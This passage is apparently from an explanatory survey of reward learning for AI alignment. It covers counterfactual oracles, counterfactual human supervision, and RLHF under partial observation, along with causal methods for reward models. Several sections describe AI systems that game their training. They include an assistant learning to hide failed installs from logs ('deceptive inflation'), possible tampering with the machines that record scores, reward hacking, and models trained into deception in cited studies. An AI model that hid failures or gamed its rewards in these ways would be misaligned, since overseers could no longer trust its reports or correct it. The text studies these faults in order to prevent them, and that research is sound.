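*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers disappear only in the oracle's planning model. People can then read every real answer, but the forecasts depend on the model being right about a situation that may never occur.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied a similar idea to human supervision. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, a system tosses a biased coin before each decision and consults a person only if it lands heads, perhaps 0.001% of the time. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. Because the system doesn't wait for the answer, the person can spend days on it, or a committee can provide it.

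At that rate, a warehouse with 1,000 machines that each make 300 decisions a day would need about three reviews a day. The reviews would take little of people's time, but they would reveal rare errors slowly. If the machines made a serious mistake in one decision out of 10,000, a reviewer would see one about every nine years. Christiano expected a capable system to infer many of the judgments it wasn't given from other evidence. For example, someone who has heard "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping them. A weaker system would need more reviews, and the rate can't fall to zero because reviewers need practice and the system needs some data.

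Even with perfect predictions, the system would repeat any mistake the person would have made. The predictions also have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. In another of Christiano's proposals, the system takes the action it expects a person to rate most highly after long thought. Suppose the system assigns a 1% chance to a bridge collapsing, and the person knows whether the bridge is sound. If she rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the system will cross. To prevent this, she would have to rate crossing an unsound bridge far lower than taking a harmless detour.

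Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that the oracle and the system with a human supervisor are trained the same way. Each keeps learning from a random sample of its own cases and can't predict which cases will be sampled. The sample is therefore representative of all its work, just as the customers given random discounts at the till were representative of all customers. If conditions change, the sample changes too, although the system may perform badly while it adjusts.

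Random sampling doesn't determine what goal a trained system will have. Alex Turner objected in a comment that the scoring takes place on a physical machine, which a system might tamper with. Dai agreed that in every training episode without tampering, a system that aims to be accurate would behave identically to one that aims for a high recorded score. Christiano replied that the usual training method doesn't reward tampering. That makes a system that aims for a high recorded score less likely, but the training scores still can't rule it out.

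### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Developers of language models already use a form of predicted approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare some of a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, including many that nobody has judged.

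The standard theory assumes that evaluators see everything that happened and choose between sequences of events according to the logit formula, with each sequence's true total reward, or *return*, as its utility. Unlimited comparisons then identify every return up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. But an evaluator may see only a summary or a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that she then compares the returns she expects given what she believes happened, in which case standard RLHF learns how good the work looks to her.

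Suppose an assistant fails to install a program. The user puts a value of −8 on a failure that appears in the log and −10 on one that the assistant hides. An empty log could also mean that the assistant never tried, which she values at 0. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, it is worth

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −1

to her. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant that hiding a failure is 7 points better than reporting it, when it is really 2 points worse. Hiding would stop paying only if she thought that more than 80% of empty logs hid a failure.

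Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the assistant looks better because the user overestimates its work. Distrustful users can cause the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the assistant sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated. For instance, a doctoral student might spend a whole weekly meeting describing past work and leave no time to plan the next steps. Lang and colleagues prove that when the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks best but isn't optimal must show at least one of these faults compared with any optimal policy that looks worse.

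Can we correct the feedback if we know what the user believed? In the example, we know that an empty log is worth −1 to her, and that she gave hiding a 10% chance. If a is the value of not trying and b the value of hiding a failure,

0.9a + 0.1b = −1

The true values, a = 0 and b = −10, fit this equation, but so do a = −2 and b = 8, which would make hiding a failure desirable. Feedback on logs that openly record "not attempted" could establish that a = 0, and the equation would then give b = −10.

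In general, let B be a table giving the probability that the evaluator assigns to each sequence of events after each observation. Adding a list of amounts G′, one for each sequence, to the true returns leaves her feedback unchanged if

BG′ = 0

The feedback identifies the return up to a constant if and only if zero is the only such G′ that a reward function could produce. When this condition holds, small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred return. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result about discount factors, in which a tiny error could ruin the inference. When the condition fails, some returns that fit the feedback perfectly can lead to worse policies than ignoring the problem.

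Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four toy cases with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three cases. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case had not identified the return.

With real evaluators, researchers would have to find out what each person believes about work she hasn't seen. People don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex task, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what evaluators expect about the features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) also addresses this problem.

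The problem does occur in language models. Lang and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback from evaluators with a partial view or too little time led to deceptive behaviour. The models in those studies are now old, and the studies provide no evidence that the correction works. The tests of inverse reward design, counterfactual rewards and the counterfactual oracle described above all used small simulations, so they are weak evidence of how these designs would work in a language model.

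Developers could also give evaluators more information, for instance by paying for a full inspection of some of the work and combining it with cheaper judgements of the rest. Or evaluators could ask the AI system about what they didn't see. They would then need a way to check whether its answers matched its internal representations, and to translate those representations into terms they understood.

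## Do causal methods improve reward models trained on human comparisons?

Even evaluators who see all of a language model's work can judge only a tiny share of the responses it might give, so a reward model has to predict how they would judge the rest. Since about 2023, researchers have used ideas from causal inference to find out when these predictions fail and to improve them. Most report gains, but nearly all on benchmarks or in simulations.

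### From choices to rewards

Developers usually fit a reward model with the *Bradley-Terry* formula, which is the logit formula for two options. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y to another response y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Training makes the recorded choices as likely as possible by minimising

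−Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response the person chose and y_l is the one she rejected.

The reward is a latent variable and, as with the commuters' utilities, we can infer only differences in it from choices. If 75% of people prefer one of two answers, its reward is higher by ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1. Because people compare only answers to the same prompt, the zero point can differ between prompts. The scores can rank two poems written for the same prompt, but they can't show whether a good poem is worth more than a good recipe.

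### Responses as treatments

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this as a problem of causal inference. The treatment is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is the person's choice. The aim is to predict her choices between responses she never saw, and the three assumptions behind the adjustment formula become:

- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one she would make if she saw those texts.
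- **Unconfoundedness:** people who judge one kind of text have the same preferences, on average, as people who judge another kind.
- **Positivity:** every prompt and pair of responses has some chance of appearing.

Positivity is unrealistic for text, because even a huge dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker assumptions. *Latent sufficiency* means that a limited set of features, such as topic, accuracy and length, captures everything about a text that affects its reward. *Latent positivity* means that every combination of these features has some chance of occurring. We can then predict a choice between two new responses from past choices between responses with the same features:

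E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | z_x, z, z′]

L is 1 if the person picks response y and 0 if she picks y′. The prompt has features z_x, and the two responses have features z and z′. The prompt's features matter even though both responses share the prompt, because people may want more concise writing in a summary than in a story.

Latent positivity fails when two features always occur together. If every complete answer in the data is also long, we can't tell from the choices whether people want completeness or length. The shop that discounted cold drinks only on warm days had the same problem. Nobody gives the reward model a list of the features that matter, so it may also learn to reward length when people wanted completeness.

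### When two good features go together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset that includes scores from 0 to 5 for each answer's truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to label pairs of answers. They trained each reward model on 15,000 labelled pairs without giving it the scores.

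The researchers selected training pairs to set the correlation between how much more truthful one answer was than the other and how much better it followed instructions. They then tested the models on new pairs with the same correlation, and on shifted pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
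| Accuracy on familiar pairs | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on shifted pairs | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. The shifted pairs seem harder even without correlation, so the fairest measure of the damage is the 6.7-point fall along the bottom row. A developer who tested only on familiar pairs would see a fall of less than two points. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so real data can be close to the third column.

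If one answer is better on both features, it wins however much each feature counts. Only pairs where the features disagree can reveal their weights. If the leads follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

This is 50% when ρ is 0, 30% when it is 0.6, and 14% when it is 0.9. The weights are still identified in all three cases, so more data would help. If the correlation were perfect, there would be no such pairs, and more data of the same kind would not help.

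### When people write their own prompts

Developers often collect comparisons from users who write a prompt and then choose between two answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this can violate unconfoundedness, because whatever leads a user to ask a question may also affect which answer they prefer. In their example, medical experts ask more specialised questions and also prefer more technical answers.

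Suppose experts are 10% of users but write 80% of the specialised prompts. Experts prefer the technical answer 90% of the time, and other users prefer it 30% of the time. The technical answer then wins 78% of the comparisons on these prompts. If all users asked such questions equally often, it would win only 36%. The reward model would correctly predict the preferences of the people who ask these questions now, but it would be wrong if many other users started asking them.

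The remedy is to predict choices separately for each kind of user, which requires every kind of user to have judged every kind of text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied what happens when this condition nearly fails, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. People chose the more helpful answer in one half of the dataset and the more harmless answer in the other, where the prompts were often meant to provoke harmful behaviour. An extended version adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as which answer to a harmful prompt is more helpful.

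They varied how often the objective matched the type of prompt in the training data, and compared three reward models. All three received the objective as an input:

- The **base** model processes the text and the objective together.
- The **multihead** model first extracts features from the text without using the objective. It then has a separate output, or head, for each objective.
- The **adversarial** model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from those features. Training pushes the features to make this guess fail, so that they carry less information about the type of prompt.

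The table shows accuracy on mismatched cases, where the objective and the type of prompt differ:

| Matching cases in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

In the last row, no model reaches 55%, although all score between 64% and 68% on matching cases. The training data contain no mismatched cases, and neither remedy can make up for their absence.

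Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say the multihead design makes the model more robust to confounding. However, its lead over the base model is largest (2.9 points) when there is no confounding and almost disappears at 90%, so the multihead model may simply be a better model. The adversarial training looks more like a remedy for confounding, since it adds only 0.8 points in the first row but 2.7 in the second. Better data helped more than either design. The adversarial model is ten points more accurate in the first row than in the last.

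The models here were given each user's objective, which developers rarely know in practice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts at random to a representative group of people. They also suggest asking people to explain their choices and generating pairs of responses that differ in only one feature.

### Could an instrument replace the missing information?

Instrumental variables can sometimes deal with a confounder that nobody recorded. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes one to combat *reward hacking*, in which a language model earns high scores from the reward model without giving people what they want. The instrument Z is a randomly assigned template that fixes the format of a response but not its content. If D is the response and Y the person's true preference, the estimated effect of quality is

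Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D)

This generalizes the calculation for the clinic that sent letters recommending a drug. It would replace unconfoundedness with the assumption that the template affects people's preferences only through the quality of the response. But a template changes the format, a surface feature that people may reward for its own sake, so the proposed instrument seems to violate that assumption. Random templates would be better suited to measuring how much the format itself influences people. Fokoué's simulation of reward hacking uses double machine learning instead, so it doesn't test the instrument.

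### People who want different things

Assigning prompts at random would remove the confounding, but people would still disagree about the answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who they are or which instructions they followed.

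Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grants, while each of the other users gains 20. Mentioning the grants then raises utility by 3.2 units on average. But if every user chooses the answer they prefer, 80% choose the one that leaves the grants out, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the answer that mentions them a reward 1.4 lower.

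If low-income students gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4, but everyone would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the ranking of options by average utility from comparisons with hidden context. The standard method recovers this ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option.

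They also prove that if every pair of options is equally likely to be compared, the Bradley-Terry method ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an option wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this method can fail to rank first an option that would beat every other one head-to-head. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward. The 60% could give A the highest reward by falsely ranking B last.

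Siththaranjan and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't assume everyone shares one reward function. Their reward model predicts a range of rewards for each response, which is wide where people's feedback conflicts. When they trained it on both halves of HH-RLHF without saying which objective applied, the text explained 53% of the variation in reward, compared with 89% and 77% when they trained on each half alone. Developers can use a low percentage as a warning that something important is missing from the data.

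A cautious model can also score each response by a value near the bottom of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts, and the best cautious model did so for 13.4%. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. These figures don't measure how a chatbot trained with these reward models would behave.

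*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that comparisons of two options are not enough to learn how people's utilities for different options are correlated, but that asking for the best of three is. For example, people would split evenly on every pair among A, B and C if all six rankings were equally common, but also if half the people ranked them A, B, C and half C, B, A. If asked for the best of three, a third of people would choose B in the first case and nobody would in the second. The paper also reports better personalised predictions on several real datasets.

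*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of her comparisons. The approach avoids averaging over people but assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of the same known features.

### Rewriting a response to change one feature

Researchers can also test what a reward model has learned by having it score different versions of the same text. A person's choice between two texts is recorded only once, but a reward model can score any number of versions. It is difficult, however, to produce a version that differs from the original in only one respect.

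In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite each response and found that it also made unintended changes, such as correcting typos. In one test, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The reward model gave one of these reviews a score of −7.6 and gave a version rewritten to begin with a consonant −5.6. The rewrite had also corrected the typos, so the higher score doesn't show that the reward model penalizes opening vowels.

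The solution is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original feature, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite began with a vowel, had no typos and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. Across the whole dataset, this method's estimates stayed near zero as more typos were added, while the simpler methods showed a false effect that grew.

The method works without a list of confounders, but it assumes that the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature under study. The feature must also make sense for the text. For example, a request to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

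Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison suggested. They conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly a product of poor measurement. But they note that it's unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature affects a language model trained with that reward model.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) uses rewriting to train a model that explains a reward model's scores. Each explanation names a feature, and it passes if adding that feature to the lower-scoring response raises the score and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers the score. In the best case, 48% of explanations passed, compared with 36% for GPT-4o.

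They also used the explanations to retrain reward models. They added superficial features, such as padding, to responses that people had rejected, so that the reward model would learn that these features don't make a worse answer better. This creates some of the combinations that latent positivity requires. One reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to 74.8%, so the targeting accounts for less than half of the gain. The strongest reward model gained about one point in total.

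Someone must decide which features are superficial, and that decision is a normative assumption. He et al. used a language model to help make it. One of the six features they listed as superficial is adding precise uncertainty ranges, which some users may want.

### Asking people for their reasons

A person's stated reason can help when two features always occur together. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who always prefers a robot to pick up a large red box over a small blue one. If she says she prefers the red box because it is larger, the robot should choose a large blue box over a small red one.

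Their method represents the robot's behaviour as a list of numbers φ and the stated reason as another list ψ. It then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ, φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Training makes the first part account for the person's choice. In the stricter version of the method, training also pushes the rest to contribute equally to the rewards of both options.

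Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots handling cubes. The larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and blue when the task was to place it. They then swapped the colours. On the picking task, a standard reward model trained on that task alone chose correctly 54% of the time, and one trained on both tasks 60% of the time. Adding reasons for the preferences raised accuracy to 82%, and giving reasons for only a quarter of the pairs still achieved 78%. With four tasks, however, adding reasons lowered accuracy on pulling from 91% to 86%.

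The reason makes up for some of the variation missing from the data, but probably not all of it. If every larger cube were red, the network could learn to associate the word "larger" with red. Training on tasks with opposite colours helps prevent this.

The method also assumes that people know and report their real reasons. This experiment couldn't test that, because a program generated both the preferences and the reasons. Simulated robots trained with the new rewards also performed better, but Hwang and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on real robots.

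*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, 2025) studied real people and tried to make their choices fit the formula, rather than changing the formula to fit their choices. It showed them the quantities that the formula uses, trained them to follow it, or changed the wording of the question. Each approach had a significant effect for at least one formula. The aim is to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves, which are unobserved.

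### Separating causal from spurious features

Other methods try to make the reward model ignore irrelevant features without requiring new human input. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides earlier causal methods into those that weaken the influence of spurious features and those that strengthen that of the intended ones. Many methods need a list of the features to control. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this requirement in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*.

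The network splits its internal representation of a response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part and computes the reward only from the causal part. A second network predicts people's choices from the non-causal part, and training adjusts that part to make those predictions less accurate. A penalty also limits how much information the causal part can hold.

On unfamiliar mathematics data, the method chose the preferred response 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. On unfamiliar dialogue data, it scored 62.3%, compared with 60.7% for the best alternative. Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of a misleading cue by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. The standard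 model's accuracy on familiar types of data fell by 11.4 points, while the new method's fell by only 1.7.

It isn't obvious why the method resists this cue. The phrase helps predict people's choices, so the second network should remove it from the non-causal part and leave it in the causal part. The limit on information may explain some of the benefit. In any case, if every large box were red, either size or colour could end up in the part called causal.

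Yang and colleagues also trained language models with their reward model. On unfamiliar mathematics benchmarks, the resulting model gave the right final answer 89.6% of the time, compared with 83.1% for a model trained with a standard reward model and 88.5% for the next best method. These results are stronger evidence than accuracy on comparisons, because they measure how often the trained model's answers match known solutions.

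In dialogue, a language model acting as judge preferred the new model's answers in 51% of unfamiliar cases and the standard model's in 16%, with ties in the rest. The judge is from the same Qwen family as the models underlying the reward models, so the judge and the reward models may share some of the same mistakes. A comparison by people would show whether users also prefer the new answers.
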